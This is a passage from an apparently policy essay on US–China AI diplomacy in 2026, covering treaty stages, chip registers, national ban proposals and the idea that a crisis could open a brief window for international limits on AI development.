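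| Step in 2026 | What it commits the two governments to | Does it limit AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | No |
| Incident channel, September | Setting up a channel, with no public rules for its use | No |
| Bessent's speech, November | Nothing by itself, but it raises the prospect of sharing test methods | No |
| Shenzhen understanding, November | Concerns military decisions | No |

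Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so a limit on development seemed unlikely to be on the agenda.

These steps still resemble the early stages of the path that Scher and colleagues describe. The first stage consists of joint declarations and chip tracking. The second adds secure communication channels, advance notice of large training runs and annual confidential disclosures. Binding limits come only in the third. The two governments have agreed on a channel from the second stage but have not publicly committed to the chip tracking in the first.

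### What one country could prepare

A government can do much of the groundwork for a treaty alone. Under the draft treaty, it would have four months to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s. Britain's cybersecurity bill generally covers data centres only above a power threshold about 50 times what a cluster of that size draws. Even a willing government could not make an accurate declaration if it knew only about its largest sites. A chip register, inspection powers and whistleblower protection would help with this groundwork and also be useful domestically.

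Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes a similar case for American diplomacy, because it would create options for managing automated AI research jointly. This is a sensible reason to spend early, because a government doesn't have to be certain it will want a limit.

Shared tests would particularly help with an agreed pace of AI development, because American and Chinese officials could not enforce a rule based on capability if they measured capability differently. They could start by separately testing the same openly released model and comparing results, without either side revealing a secret system. Shared alerts could help each government learn whether the other reports its failures honestly. A country might still hide its worst failure, so a good record on small incidents would be encouraging but not conclusive.

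A treaty could become harder to achieve because of other national preparations, such as the hidden data centres in Mazarr's plan or defences strong enough to cause the risk compensation discussed earlier.

Campaigners hope national bans could come first. ControlAI is promoting a bill in Britain, and the American senator Bernie Sanders plans one in the United States. The AI Futures Project also sees advantages in starting with domestic regulation, although its earlier plan put international coordination first. An American ban would directly affect many of the leading developers, but Scher and colleagues estimate that it might gain only six months if China carried on. A British ban would cover far less frontier development.

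An early ban would be useful mainly for what it let a government offer in negotiations. Parliament or Congress could pass a law that took effect only when named countries adopted equivalent rules. The country would then avoid slowing down alone, and its rivals would see that it had already settled the question at home. This would work best if each state was willing to hold back as long as the others did. A named state that wanted to race regardless could keep the law from taking effect by refusing to adopt equivalent rules.

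### A brief chance after a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree to serious limits under present conditions. They expect the best chance to come after a crisis, which could create a "narrow opening" by making inaction too damaging. The Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Basel III rules for banks. They do not want a crisis, and they warn that one would not guarantee good cooperation, citing the disjointed response to COVID-19.

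They therefore recommend preparing treaty texts in separate parts that governments could adopt quickly, with red lines already agreed. They also recommend giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and enough funding to carry it out. They want governments to decide in advance what would trigger their emergency powers, and to set up back channels between officials and experts.

Their paper appeared in March 2026, so the incidents of that summer offer an early test. Within 11 weeks of the start of the Hugging Face attack, American and Chinese leaders agreed to create an incident channel, though they may have had other reasons. They did not agree to any limit. This outcome is closer to the Chernobyl example, which led to safety norms and openness about accidents, than to the banking one, in which Basel III imposed stronger capital requirements. The damage in 2026 was small, and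 a worse incident might have more effect.

Relying on a crisis to bring about international limits is dangerous because the first serious loss of control might be irrecoverable, leaving no chance to agree on limits afterwards. Even a recoverable crisis could make agreement harder if governments blamed each other before they knew whose system was responsible.

The kind of agreement governments have drafted in advance would therefore matter. In the first days of a crisis, they could adopt a short one on sharing evidence and coordinating shutdowns, which would be useful even before anyone knew the cause. A cap on training could follow while public attention lasted. Governments might sign both within weeks, but they would also need trained inspectors and reliable chip records, which a crisis would not supply.
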